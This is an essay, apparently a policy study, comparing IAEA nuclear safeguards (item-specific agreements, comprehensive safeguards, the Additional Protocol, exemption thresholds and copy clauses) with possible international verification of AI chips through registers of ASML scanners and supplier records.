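# From item-specific to comprehensive nuclear safeguards as a model for AI chip verification

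## What nuclear safeguards and AI chip verification set out to check

Nuclear safeguards are the declarations, records, measurements and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not use peaceful nuclear material and plants to make weapons. They began as a condition of trade, because states that sold reactors wanted to know what the buyers did with them. Later they covered all the nuclear material in a state, and from 1997 inspectors also looked for undeclared activities. Some researchers treat this history as a model for a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI), under which inspectors would check how many advanced AI chips a state makes and where the chips go. A small number of firms build the machines that make such chips, so their sales records are an obvious place to start. But a state may learn to build the machines itself, and inspectors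 would then need other evidence to cover what the suppliers' records miss.

### The IAEA and the nuclear fuel cycle

The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. Its Statute, in force since July 1957, gives it the tasks of spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy and checking that nobody puts its help to military use. Membership does not oblige a state to accept inspection (IAEA, 2021). A state accepts inspection by signing a safeguards agreement, usually because a treaty requires one. The main treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Every other party gives up nuclear weapons and must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025.

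Inspectors check uranium as it moves through a chain of plants called the nuclear fuel cycle. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists the steps in *Fuel cycle*. Mills concentrate mined uranium into a powder called yellowcake, and a conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when heated. An enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction and makes up less than one percent of natural uranium. A fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into fuel for reactors. The spent fuel goes into storage or, in some countries, to a reprocessing plant that recovers the usable material left in it.

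Two of these steps, enrichment and reprocessing, can produce material for a bomb. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while a weapon takes about 90 percent. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons*, getting from natural uranium to reactor grade takes a lot of time and resources, and getting from there to weapons grade is easier and quicker. Inside a reactor, uranium-238, the common isotope, captures neutrons and turns through a series of reactions into plutonium-239, which can also be used in a bomb. The plutonium sits in the fuel rods among highly radioactive by-products. In reprocessing, operators dissolve the rods in nitric acid and separate the plutonium chemically, as the Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) describes.

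Inspectors concentrate on these two steps because, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Nuclear 101* explains, getting enough such material is the hardest technical part of building a bomb. But *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2021), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, points out that every step is part of a peaceful fuel cycle and that none by itself signals an intent to build weapons. Since the existence of a plant proves little, inspectors have to find out what happens to the material inside.

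The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France declassified most nuclear technology in 1955 but kept enrichment secret. By 1983, ten or more countries had enrichment technology anyway, according to the booklet *IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 1983). The first weapon states had mostly begun with gaseous diffusion, but most of these countries used other methods, such as the gas centrifuge, so even a complete list of buyers of diffusion equipment would have missed them.

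### Detection without prevention

The IAEA can detect and report breaches, but it has no police, and it wrote in 1983 that it could not physically prevent a state from breaking its agreement. When inspectors find a breach, or cannot do their work, the Director General informs the Board of Governors, a body of member states. The Board can call on the state to comply, and must report a breach to the United Nations Security Council. If the state still does nothing, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment it supplied. Anything harsher is up to other governments, which rarely commit to a response in advance. A state can also leave the NPT on three months' notice.

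Within these limits, safeguards still let a state show its neighbours that it is keeping its promises, and they help deter cheating by creating a risk of early discovery. The 1983 booklet describes assurance as the main purpose and deterrence as a subsidiary one.

Iran shows what inspectors can still report after they lose access. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites* (2026) reports that inspectors have been shut out of some key sites since the war of June 2025, and that the IAEA estimates Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the war. In January 2026 the agency wrote to the Iranian government that without declarations, reports and access to the affected plants, it would not be able to conclude that Iran had diverted nothing. Iran answered that acts of aggression and continuing threats prevented normal safeguards, according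 to the IAEA (2026). The agency reached no finding on whether Iran had diverted the uranium. Reporting that inspectors can no longer tell is itself a warning to governments, and any chip inspectorate would need the authority to issue one.

### Three systems of safeguards

The agency runs three systems, each with a wider reach than the one before. Item-specific safeguards came first, and three states outside the NPT still have them: India, Israel and Pakistan, as Liou, in *Legally bound*, an article in the agency's bulletin, points out. Comprehensive safeguards followed from a Latin American treaty of 1967 and then from the NPT. The third system, the Additional Protocol of 1997, was the agency's answer to the discovery of undeclared nuclear work in Iraq, in the account of Aparo, in *IAEA safeguards*, who headed the agency's safeguards department. Put briefly, and following the agency's legal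 brief and an undated IAEA overview of its inspections, they compare like this:

| | Item-specific safeguards | Comprehensive safeguards | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers inspection** | A supply deal, or the state's own request, puts an item on the list | The state has nuclear material in peaceful use | A question about the state's declarations, or a check for undeclared activity |
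| **What the state declares** | The listed material, plants and equipment | All nuclear material in peaceful activities, and the design of the plants that handle it | Also mines, fuel-cycle research, all buildings on nuclear sites, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment |
| **Where inspectors may go** | Places with listed items | Set points in declared plants; other places only by special inspection | Any building on a nuclear site and other parts of the fuel cycle, mostly at 24 hours' notice |
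| **What they can conclude** | The listed items stayed in peaceful use | The declared material stayed in peaceful use | Together with comprehensive safeguards: all nuclear material in the state stayed in peaceful use |

An inspector working under an item-specific agreement may be right about every listed reactor and know nothing about an unlisted building across the road. The Additional Protocol goes furthest, but it only adds to an agreement that a state already has, and the agency does not draw the stronger conclusion just because a state has signed. According to an EU statement to the agency's Board in June 2026, the agency had drawn that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol in force.

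### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models, mostly in data centres. It starts as a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. The factory, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer one layer at a time. A deposition tool covers the surface with a thin film of metal or insulator, and another machine spreads a light-sensitive coating over the film. In the next step, lithography, a scanner projects the layer's pattern onto the coating from a template called a mask, one small area of the wafer at a time. A chemical bath washes away part of the coating, and an etching tool cuts into the film where the coating is gone. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times, with other steps in between to polish the surface or change how well the silicon conducts. An advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the fab.

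The result is a wafer of unfinished processors, called dies. A wafer holds about sixty of the largest dies, and some of them will not work. After testing and sawing, a packaging plant mounts each good die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a base with very dense wiring, because the processor would otherwise be idle much of the time for lack of data. A finished AI chip therefore depends on a logic fab, a separate memory fab and a packaging plant, often in different countries, and an inspector could in principle count output at any of the three.

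The scanner largely determines how fine the circuits can be. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners are the older type, and the most advanced of them use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer lines in one exposure. Air and glass absorb light of that wavelength, so an EUV scanner has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses, which is one reason so few firms have tried to build one.

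A treaty that covered only EUV scanners, which are rare, large and hard to copy, would leave out DUV machines that have already made AI chips in quantity. A fab can get finer lines out of a DUV scanner by splitting one layer's pattern over several exposures, though this adds steps, slows production and yields more faulty dies. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, and it used that process to make Nvidia's A100, a data-centre AI chip released in 2020.

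### Why a treaty might count chips

Chips are physical objects, and developers need thousands of them to train the largest models, whereas an algorithm cannot be seen from outside and a file can be copied in seconds. The amount of computation used in training is also a rough guide to what a model can do. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue that inspectors should mainly track chips and their supply chain instead of hunting for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, while hidden data centres may be hard to find, and improved methods of distributed training will let many small sites work together as one large one. Under their scheme, inspectors would first establish where the chips are, then monitor them with cameras, inspections or tamper-resistant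 mechanisms on the chips themselves.

A count of chips has weaknesses as a measure of danger, and its proponents concede several. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, so a limit that is safe one year may be too loose a few years later. Most chips that run finished models can also train new ones, so an inspector can know where every chip is without knowing what it is being used for. A limit on AI development therefore requires other checks inside the data centre once the chips have been counted.

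No AI chip treaty exists, and MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the same study still treats any such agreement as hypothetical. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring fabs as one way to establish where chips are at the start. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches how inspectors might verify a state's chip accounts and catch chips on their way to undeclared places.

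Baker saw similarities to the nuclear case: the rules would bind companies as well as governments, inspectors would face well-funded opponents, and they would have to check a whole country's stock of goods with civilian uses without exposing secrets. He expected states to accept only less costly checks for AI, which was a low security priority in 2023, but thought this might change as the risks became more pressing.

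### A material on one side, machines on the other

The main difference between the two cases is that nuclear inspectors track a material, while chip inspectors would track machines and manufactured goods.

In 1983 the IAEA explained why nuclear material was the first thing to come under international inspection. It is used in the most destructive weapon ever built, and it is far easier to account for than explosives, poison gas or bacteria because instruments can readily detect and accurately measure most of it. In the early years it was also scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries, so in most places accounting could start from zero. Advanced chips are also expensive and come from few places. But a crated AI chip emits no radiation that would distinguish it from other electronics, and accounting could not start from zero because data centres around the world already hold large stocks.

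Nuclear material is also useful to inspectors because a state can't make a bomb without it. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a state needs uranium to put through its centrifuges, wherever it got them. Comprehensive safeguards can therefore largely ignore who built a plant. The 1983 booklet even calls the agency's right to inspect a plant that supposedly holds no nuclear material "somewhat unclear". Inspectors can't rely on silicon in the same way, because it is abundant and the same wafers are used for chips in cars and telephones. They have to track the scanners and other chipmaking tools, and the finished chips, so it matters much more whether a tool came from a foreign supplier with sales records or was made domestically.

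Missing a machine is also a different kind of error from missing a quantity of material, because a machine can keep producing. Eight kilograms of plutonium, the agency's estimate of what one bomb takes, are still eight kilograms a year after someone hides them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a hidden chip production line finishes 1,000 wafers a month, each with sixty dies, and that half the dies work. It would make 30,000 processors a month if memory and packaging kept pace, or 5,000 in about five days. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of the size of a site that might join others in a covert training run.

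There is no agreed figure for chips equivalent to the eight kilograms used in nuclear safeguards. The nuclear figure reflects some policy judgment as well as physics, but it is tied to the amount of material needed for a bomb. A figure for chips would depend on which AI systems the treaty was meant to prevent, and would need revising as training methods improved.

Nuclear safeguards do involve tracking some equipment. By 1983 the agency was applying safeguards to heavy water, zirconium tubes and reactor-grade graphite, as well as to whole plants and their equipment. The item-specific agreements could list a piece of equipment by name, along with any nuclear material it later produced. Nuclear inspectors working under these agreements came closest to doing the job a chip inspector would have.

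## Item-specific safeguards: inspecting what was supplied

Before the IAEA had inspectors, states that sold reactors checked their own exports. They required the buyer to declare that the goods were for peaceful use only, and some sent national inspectors to confirm it, according to Bytchkov and Carlson's *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*. The IAEA drew on this practice when it wrote its rules in the 1960s. A state promised not to use particular items for any military purpose, and the agency's inspectors checked those items.

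The IAEA's rules are in *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), usually called INFCIRC/66/Rev.2. Its standard provisions bind a state only once the state has signed an agreement that includes them.

### From research reactors to fuel plants

The first version, INFCIRC/26 of 1961, dealt with small research reactors, and an addendum of 1964 extended it to large ones. A working group then reviewed the whole system. In February 1965 the Board of Governors provisionally approved a revision, printed in the IAEA's *Safeguards* (1965), that already contained the main rules on what comes under inspection and what is exempt. This revision became INFCIRC/66, to which the Board added annexes on reprocessing plants in 1966 and on conversion and fuel fabrication plants in 1968.

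The 1968 edition has no annex of this kind for enrichment plants, although its definitions count them among the "principal nuclear facilities" that can come under safeguards. A 1976 safeguards agreement between West Germany, Brazil and the agency still referred to special procedures for enrichment plants as something the Board might approve later.

The extensions enabled inspectors to work in more kinds of plant, but they did not change why a plant came under inspection.

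### What brings an item under inspection

Paragraph 15 sets out three ways an item can come under safeguards. The agency may arrange the supply of material, equipment, plants or information to a state under a project agreement. Two or more states may make a supply deal and jointly ask the agency to check it. Or a state may ask the agency to inspect some of its own nuclear activities.

A state could use the last of these for a plant it had built alone, but according to the IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989), even these agreements usually covered things that a foreign supplier had provided. In 1977, for example, Argentina and the agency concluded an agreement that covered a single contract, under which Argentina's atomic energy commission and a West German company would cooperate on making fuel elements. The title of the IAEA's *The Text of the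 Agreement of 22 July 1977* names both the company and the contract. A contract with a different company would have had to be covered separately.

A plant may contain both foreign and domestic parts, so whether it counts as supplied is a question of degree. Paragraph 19 covers plants supplied "wholly or substantially" under a project agreement. The Board decides whether a plant meets that test, and the document gives no percentage.

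The agency keeps a three-part inventory for each agreement. The main part lists the supplied items and the nuclear material that later comes from them. The subsidiary part lists other plants for as long as they store, process or use material listed in the main part. The inactive part lists material that is exempt from safeguards or on which safeguards are suspended.

### How safeguards pass from one item to the next

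A fixed list of supplied items would soon be useless, because a reactor makes plutonium that was not in the original shipment. Paragraph 19 therefore extends safeguards to all the nuclear material that a listed plant produces, processes or uses, wherever that material came from, and to any new material produced in listed material or by using it.

Suppose a state buys a reactor under safeguards and loads it with uranium from its own mines. Because the reactor is listed, safeguards also apply to the uranium in it and to the plutonium that forms in that uranium. Once the uranium has left the reactor and a reprocessing plant has separated the plutonium, safeguards on the uranium can end, but the plutonium stays on the list. If the state makes the plutonium into fuel for a reactor it built itself, safeguards follow the fuel there and also cover any plutonium made by using it. The 1989 study describes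 this coverage as continuing through later generations of material.

The home-built reactor is listed in the subsidiary part of the inventory only while it holds the safeguarded fuel. After the fuel leaves, the reactor is removed from the inventory and can run on the state's own uranium without inspectors. Under this system, safeguards pass from plant to material and from material to more material, but they pass from material to a plant only temporarily. The 1968 document has no rule extending them from a supplied plant to a copy of it.

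### Exemptions and mixed fuel

At a state's request, the agency exempts small amounts of nuclear material from safeguards. The limit for special fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, is one kilogram in total. Plutonium counts at its full weight, but uranium counts for less the lower its enrichment. Under the formula in paragraph 21, the one-kilogram allowance covers about 1.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, 5 kilograms at 20 percent, or 125 kilograms at 4 percent. Natural uranium has a separate limit of 10 tonnes, and thorium one of 20 tonnes. Another exemption covers plutonium from a reactor that makes no more than 100 grams a year, a rate at which it would take eighty years to make the eight kilograms that the agency counts as enough for one bomb.

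The exemption in paragraph 23 deals with a home-built reactor that burns a mixture of safeguarded and unsafeguarded fuel. Nobody can tell afterwards which plutonium atoms owe their existence to which fuel, so the rule works by proportion. Let *r* be the share of all the fissionable isotopes in the reactor that comes from safeguarded material, and let *P* be the amount of plutonium made. If *r* is below 0.3, safeguards cover *r* × *P* and the rest is exempt. If *r* is 0.3 or more, this exemption does not apply. For a reactor that makes 50 kilograms of plutonium, the rule gives these results:

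| Safeguarded share of the fissionable isotopes | Plutonium under safeguards | Plutonium exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 kg | 45 kg |
| 20% | 10 kg | 40 kg |
| 29% | 14.5 kg | 35.5 kg |
| 30% | 50 kg | none |

With a 20 percent share, 40 kilograms of plutonium are outside safeguards, enough for five bombs by the agency's figure. Raising the share from 29 to 30 percent changes the status of more than 35 kilograms. A state that wants to keep plutonium away from inspectors therefore has a strong reason to stay just under the threshold. The ratio stays fixed until the reactor's loading changes, so the state can plan for it.

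Paragraph 23 doesn't help a state whose reactor is on the list, because it applies only where safeguarded fuel is the sole reason for covering the plutonium. All 50 kilograms of plutonium from a supplied reactor are safeguarded, even if the reactor burns only domestic uranium.

Plants that handle safeguarded and unsafeguarded material together pose a similar problem. In a reprocessing plant outside safeguards, inspectors may by agreement inspect only the spent fuel store until the operator moves safeguarded fuel into the process. If the operator can't measure, sample or process that fuel separately, the whole run comes under safeguards. At the end, the state and the agency agree which part of the output will stay on the list. For blended batches, the 1968 annex uses the 0.3 threshold again. If safeguarded material supplies at least 30 percent of the fissionable isotopes, and blending raises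 their concentration in the unsafeguarded part, the whole blend stays under safeguards.

### Substitution and termination

Any plutonium of the right quality can serve the same purpose, so the agency doesn't need to track particular atoms. Under paragraph 26, a state may, with the agency's consent, remove material from safeguards by substituting other material. The replacement must normally be the same element, and it must contain at least as much of the fissionable isotopes by weight, in a similar or higher concentration. A state with 10 kilograms of plutonium under safeguards and 40 outside can change which 10 kilograms the inspectors watch, but it can't reduce the amount.

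A state can also substitute other material temporarily during reprocessing. The agency may suspend safeguards on the plutonium in spent fuel for up to six months if the state places under safeguards uranium enriched to at least 90 percent, with as much uranium-235 by weight as there is plutonium. Because this uranium is also weapons material, the state has a reason to finish reprocessing and return the plutonium to safeguards.

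Safeguards end without a substitute when the material goes back to its supplier unimproved, or when the agency determines that it is used up, too dilute to matter or practically impossible to recover. Material may also go to another country, but only after the agency is satisfied that one of a few conditions holds, for example that the agency has arranged safeguards there. The last ground for termination in paragraph 26 is that the terms of the agreement no longer apply, "by expiration of the agreement or otherwise", whatever the material's condition. A buyer could therefore, in principle, wait for the agreement to expire and then keep the plutonium free of inspection.

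### The inspectors' work

The state first sends the agency design information for each plant. The agency may request only what it needs, and reviews the information only to make sure that safeguards will work there. The plant keeps accounts of its safeguarded material and records of its operation, and holds both for at least two years. For a reactor, the state sends the agency two to twelve routine reports a year. Inspectors audit the accounts, records and reports, measure and sample the material, and check the plant's instruments. They may not run the plant or give orders to its staff.

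How often inspectors may visit depends on a unit called the effective kilogram. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. Uranium enriched to 1 percent or more counts as its weight in kilograms times the square of its enrichment, so a tonne of fuel at 4 percent counts as 1.6. For a reactor, the agency uses the largest of three figures: the inventory, the yearly throughput and the most special fissionable material the reactor could make in a year. There are no routine inspections up to one effective kilogram, and at most one a year up to five. Each further five kilograms allows one more, and above sixty, inspectors have the right to enter at any time. A reactor whose largest figure was 50 kilograms of plutonium a year could get ten routine inspections a year.

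Reprocessing plants are watched much more closely. They report every month, and inspectors have access at all times if throughput exceeds five effective kilograms a year.

Inspectors under these agreements look for diversion, which in practice means the removal of nuclear material, and for misuse, which means using a listed plant or piece of equipment for a forbidden purpose. Bytchkov and Carlson judge diversion easier to detect, because inspectors can compare the accounts with what they measure. Neither of the founding documents gives an example of misuse or explains how an inspector would recognise it. The phrase "any military purpose" is also vague, and could include using a research reactor to test materials for military equipment, or putting depleted uranium into munitions. Under criteria the agency adopted later, inspectors check whether a reactor's operating reports, accounts and records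 are consistent with its own history and with similar work elsewhere, a method that depends on having an honest history to compare with.

### Closing the time limits

Experience in the 1970s led the agency and the supplier states to fill several gaps, starting with the one left by expiring agreements. In 1973 the Board agreed on guidance (GOV/1621) that an agreement should last as long as the state actually used the supplied items. According to the IAEA's 1989 study, the duties would also continue for supplied material, and for any special fissionable material made with supplied items, until the agency ended safeguards on it.

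West Germany's agreements with Brazil show the new practice. In June 1975 the two governments agreed to cooperate on reactors, enrichment, fuel and reprocessing for an initial fifteen years. The agreement, published in the United Nations treaty series, provides that safeguards would continue if it expired. The duties under a separate safeguards agreement of February 1976 lasted until safeguards had ended on all the material and every other item had been removed from the inventory.

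The Board also had to settle what "military purpose" included. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called the test peaceful. In February 1975 the Director General told the Board that the promise not to use safeguarded items for a military purpose ruled out nuclear explosive devices of any kind. Many later agreements include this ban explicitly. The older promise also forbids military uses that involve no explosion, such as fuelling a submarine.

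### Plants copied from transferred technology

A buyer who has learned how a supplied plant works may build a second one without importing anything. The agreement with Brazil therefore extended safeguards to technical information. Article 2 of the IAEA's *Texte de l'Accord de garanties du 26 février 1976* (1976) covers plants designed, built or operated with "relevant technological information" from the other country, along with nuclear material from those plants.

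Proving where an engineer got an idea would be difficult, so Article 3 adds a presumption. The supplying government gives the agency a description of any information it transfers in five fields, including enrichment, reprocessing and reactor construction. For the next twenty years, any plant or specialised equipment in the receiving country counts as a product of that information if it relies on the same, or essentially the same, physical or chemical process. If the agency received the description in 1976, a plant built in 1990 with the same process would come under safeguards without any proof of copying. A plant built in 2000 would fall outside the presumption, but Article 2 would still cover it if someone could show that it used German information. If somebody built a copy after the agreement had lapsed, the agreement would come back into force.

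This was a large extension, but it had limits. Information counted as relevant only if the government transferring it had designated it so, and publicly available information was excluded. Inspectors also had to learn that a copy existed, and the agreement gave them no general right to search Brazil for copied plants. The receiving government was supposed to notify the inspectors, normally as early as possible, and if it did not, the supplying government had to raise the matter with it. The two governments had to tell the agency about any disagreement, which could go to an arbitral tribunal.

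The similar-process test also meant that different technology could fall outside the presumption. The German programme used the jet nozzle, which separates isotopes by forcing gas at high speed along a curved wall. Brazil's navy separately developed gas centrifuges, which work by a different physical process, so a jet-nozzle transfer would not have brought them under the presumption. A protocol suspended safeguards under the agreement in October 1998, after Brazil had moved to comprehensive safeguards, and appears in an addendum to the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 26 February 1976* (1976).

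Clauses like these help only if suppliers agree on them; otherwise a buyer can go to a less demanding seller. Before the Brazilian deal was signed, the United States asked the West German government about it. According to the US State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, the government replied that it saw little prospect of a more comprehensive agreement among suppliers and, out of regard for its nuclear industry, did not want to delay any longer. Apart from requiring its consent to re-export, it planned no controls on plutonium beyond the IAEA's safeguards.

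The suppliers reached a common position within a few years. On 11 January 1978, eight states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, sent the IAEA similar letters about their nuclear exports. The agency's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978) reproduces the letters and the export guidelines. The guidelines called for safeguards on enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants that used transferred technology. The buyer was also to accept safeguards on any plant of the same type that it built during an agreed period.

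Under a later version of the guidelines, published by the IAEA (2007), the supplier and recipient should work out other means of verification if the agency decides that it can no longer apply safeguards. If the recipient refuses, it should let the supplier take back the transferred items and anything derived from them. A supplier can take back a shipment of fuel more easily than a plant that local engineers built from drawings.

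### What stayed outside

The repairs all start from a transfer between states. A plant that did not originate in such a transfer stays outside safeguards unless it takes in safeguarded material or its owner offers it for inspection. Israel is a clear example. The agency's 1989 study reports safeguards there on a 5-megawatt research reactor and a quantity of heavy water from the United States. It also lists a 26-megawatt heavy-water reactor at the Negev Nuclear Research Centre, laboratories for handling radioactive material, and a pilot plant for extracting uranium from phosphates, but reports no safeguards on any of them.

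India's power reactors show how a state can move from buying plants to building its own. Canada helped build the first two at Rajasthan, which came under safeguards. India then built two reactors of the same general type at Kalpakkam, which began operating outside safeguards in the mid-1980s. If Canada had attached a presumption like Brazil's to the Rajasthan sale, it would probably have covered the Kalpakkam reactors as copies. In 1985 India also started up Dhruva, a research reactor of its own design that makes plutonium for weapons. A 2008 arrangement put more of India's civil reactors under safeguards but left Dhruva and the Kalpakkam pair outside. One of India's later cooperation agreements with a supplier state provides that it is not meant to affect either side's unsafeguarded activities.

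Pakistan had a Canadian power reactor near Karachi under safeguards while it built a centrifuge enrichment plant at Kahuta and, later, heavy-water reactors at Khushab. Inspectors had no right to visit either site. Pakistan built Kahuta itself, but it used centrifuge designs that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had brought from the Netherlands, and its agents bought many of the parts abroad. No supplier government had agreed to these transfers, so none had asked the agency to safeguard the plant. Safeguards that start from declared sales can miss a plant that depends heavily on foreign technology if the buyers obtain it covertly.

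The IAEA's conclusions for India, Israel and Pakistan still cover only the items under safeguards. For 2024, it found that the nuclear material, facilities and other items "to which safeguards had been applied remained in peaceful activities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The finding covers the Karachi reactor and the safeguarded reactors at Rajasthan, but not Kahuta or Dhruva. The agency can truthfully report that every item it inspects in India and Pakistan remains in peaceful use, even though both countries have tested nuclear weapons.

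## Verifying chipmaking tools through their suppliers

A chip treaty modelled on item-specific safeguards would start with the machines that foreign toolmakers have sold. Inspectors would get a list of scanners from the sellers, check that each one was still at the location its buyer had declared, and account for the chips it helped to make. Toolmakers and their governments already collect much of the evidence this would need, because the companies have to comply with export controls and the governments have to enforce them.

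### What suppliers and their governments already know

The Dutch firm ASML makes most of the world's advanced scanners. It needs Dutch export licences for many of them, and US rules can also apply because the machines contain US technology. Export controls already provide several kinds of evidence, though no state has agreed to the additions in the last column:

| Evidence | Under export controls today | What a treaty would have to add |
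|---|---|---|
| **Sales records and serial numbers** | Toolmakers keep them, and governments see those for licensed sales | A shared register of every scanner, including resold and scrapped ones |
| **Licence conditions** | The exporting state can limit who uses a tool and for what | A promise by the buyer's government as well as the buyer |
| **End-use checks** | Officials of the exporting state visit some buyers, if the host government cooperates | A right of entry for international inspectors |
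| **Servicing visits** | Toolmakers' engineers maintain the installed machines | A duty to report machines that have moved or disappeared |
| **Machine logs** | ASML receives data from its EUV scanners | Tamper-resistant logs that inspectors may read |

End-use checks are the weakest of these in China, where US officials need the commerce ministry's cooperation to carry them out. Since October 2022, if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, the US Commerce Department can put the buyer on a list of unverified firms. After another 60 days, it can move the buyer to the Entity List, which bars most sales of US goods to it without a licence. This gives the buyer a reason to press its government to allow the check, but US officials still have no right to enter the buyer's premises.

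A licence records what the buyer meant to do with a scanner at the time of sale. The Netherlands has required licences for ASML's better immersion scanners since September 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. These DUV machines use a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. The Netherlands added an older model, the NXT:1980i, a year later, though it can still approve individual sales. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group whose report the article covers, warns that a fab can buy a scanner for less advanced chips and later reassign it to 7-nanometre production. A single check after delivery would miss this, so inspectors would have to keep returning, as they do to a listed reactor.

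Machine logs could reveal such a change between visits. ASML's EUV scanners continuously send data to the company, so it can notice interruptions and unusual activity, according to an internal presentation that Bloomberg described and SoylentNews summarises. ASML counts 314 working EUV scanners and 26 retired ones, none of them in China. Customers cannot take a scanner apart, move it and reinstall it without ASML's help.

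Even so, senior US officials told Bloomberg that they had information that ASML had exported equipment associated with EUV systems to China. They would not disclose the evidence, and ASML denies the claim. When a government suspects the supplier, the supplier's records cannot settle the matter, and an inspectorate would need to compare all 340 serial numbers with the machines on site. The dispute also provides little information about DUV scanners, because nobody has shown how much data a Chinese fab would let the scanners send to the Netherlands.

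### Why it could work at first

ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners, and Nikon of Japan is the only other firm that has sold immersion scanners in quantity. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025. A register of immersion scanners would therefore grow by fewer than three entries a week.

CTS estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, excluding those in multinational firms' Chinese fabs. Of these, 270 were the NXT:1980i model, which can line up repeated exposures accurately enough to make 7-nanometre chips. The pseudonymous blogger @lithos_graphein (2026) estimates in *Lithography War* that 350 advanced scanners are in operation. Neither figure is an official count. As Tom's Hardware points out, nobody can reconstruct the CTS numbers for 2024 and 2025 from ASML's published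 accounts, although they are consistent with the company's very high Chinese sales in those years. ASML could settle the question from its order books.

China's AI chips depend on these few hundred machines. With repeated exposures, the machines can produce Huawei's Ascend AI processors, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). A complete register of foreign scanners would therefore cover nearly all publicly known Chinese AI chip production.

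The same machines could help inspectors estimate output. Suppose a scanner's log records 1.5 million wafer passes in a year, and each AI-chip wafer needs 30 passes on that type of machine. The scanner could have made enough passes for at most 50,000 such wafers, or 3 million dies at 60 per wafer. If the fab declares 20,000 AI wafers, it has to explain the other 900,000 passes. It might say they were for phone chips, and inspectors could then ask to see the masks or sample some wafers.

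### From a foreign tool to the chips it makes

A treaty would have to define which chips are subject to inspection because they were made with a foreign tool. US export law already links goods to the tools used to make them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of listed US technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that the production of Huawei's Ascend chips had probably broken US export rules, and that firms using the chips without permission risked penalties.

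A similar nuclear rule extends safeguards from a supplied reactor to its plutonium and to later generations of material. A government accepts that rule when it signs the safeguards agreement, and the rule leads to an inventory and inspections. The US rule is national law, applies without the other government's consent, and stops at direct products. It only requires a licence, so the Commerce Department can punish a firm that ships Ascend chips without one but cannot enter a Chinese fab to count them.

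The treaty would also need a rule for lines that mix foreign and domestic tools. If two of a line's ten scanners are foreign and it finishes 10,000 wafers of AI chips a month, a proportional rule would cover 20 percent of the output, or 2,000 wafers. A rule that covers the whole line if any tool is foreign would cover all 10,000. A third option copies the threshold that nuclear safeguards use for mixed fuel. Coverage would be proportional if the foreign share is below 30 percent, and the whole line would be covered at 30 percent or more.

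| Foreign scanners out of ten | Wafers covered: proportional rule | Wafers covered: 30 percent threshold | Wafers covered: any foreign tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A proportional rule works well for plutonium because the atoms are interchangeable, but the scanners on a chipmaking line may do quite different jobs. If each wafer needs forty exposures and the line's two foreign scanners make the eight finest, they do a fifth of the work, so a proportional rule covers a fifth of the wafers, even though the line could not make any AI chips without those scanners. A rule that covers the whole line if it contains any foreign tool works better in this case.

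It also fails more abruptly. Once the fab replaces its last foreign scanner with a domestic one, coverage falls from 10,000 wafers a month to none, even if output is unchanged. Chips made earlier could stay on the register, as plutonium already produced does, but no new ones would be added.

### Would a clause on copied scanners help?

A chip treaty could also cover domestic replacements, using a presumption like the one in Brazil's 1976 agreement. For twenty years after the last delivery, any scanner in the buyer's country would count as a copy if it worked by essentially the same physical process as a supplied one.

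In principle, this would keep the ten-scanner line under inspection after the replacement. A Chinese immersion scanner that projects 193-nanometre light through water, as ASML's machines do, would count as a copy no matter who designed it. But Brazil accepted its clause as part of a deal it still wanted, while China would have to accept one for machines it already owns. Chinese toolmakers would also object that much of the physics is in textbooks and patents. An exclusion for public information, like the one in Brazil's agreement, could lead to arguments over every component.

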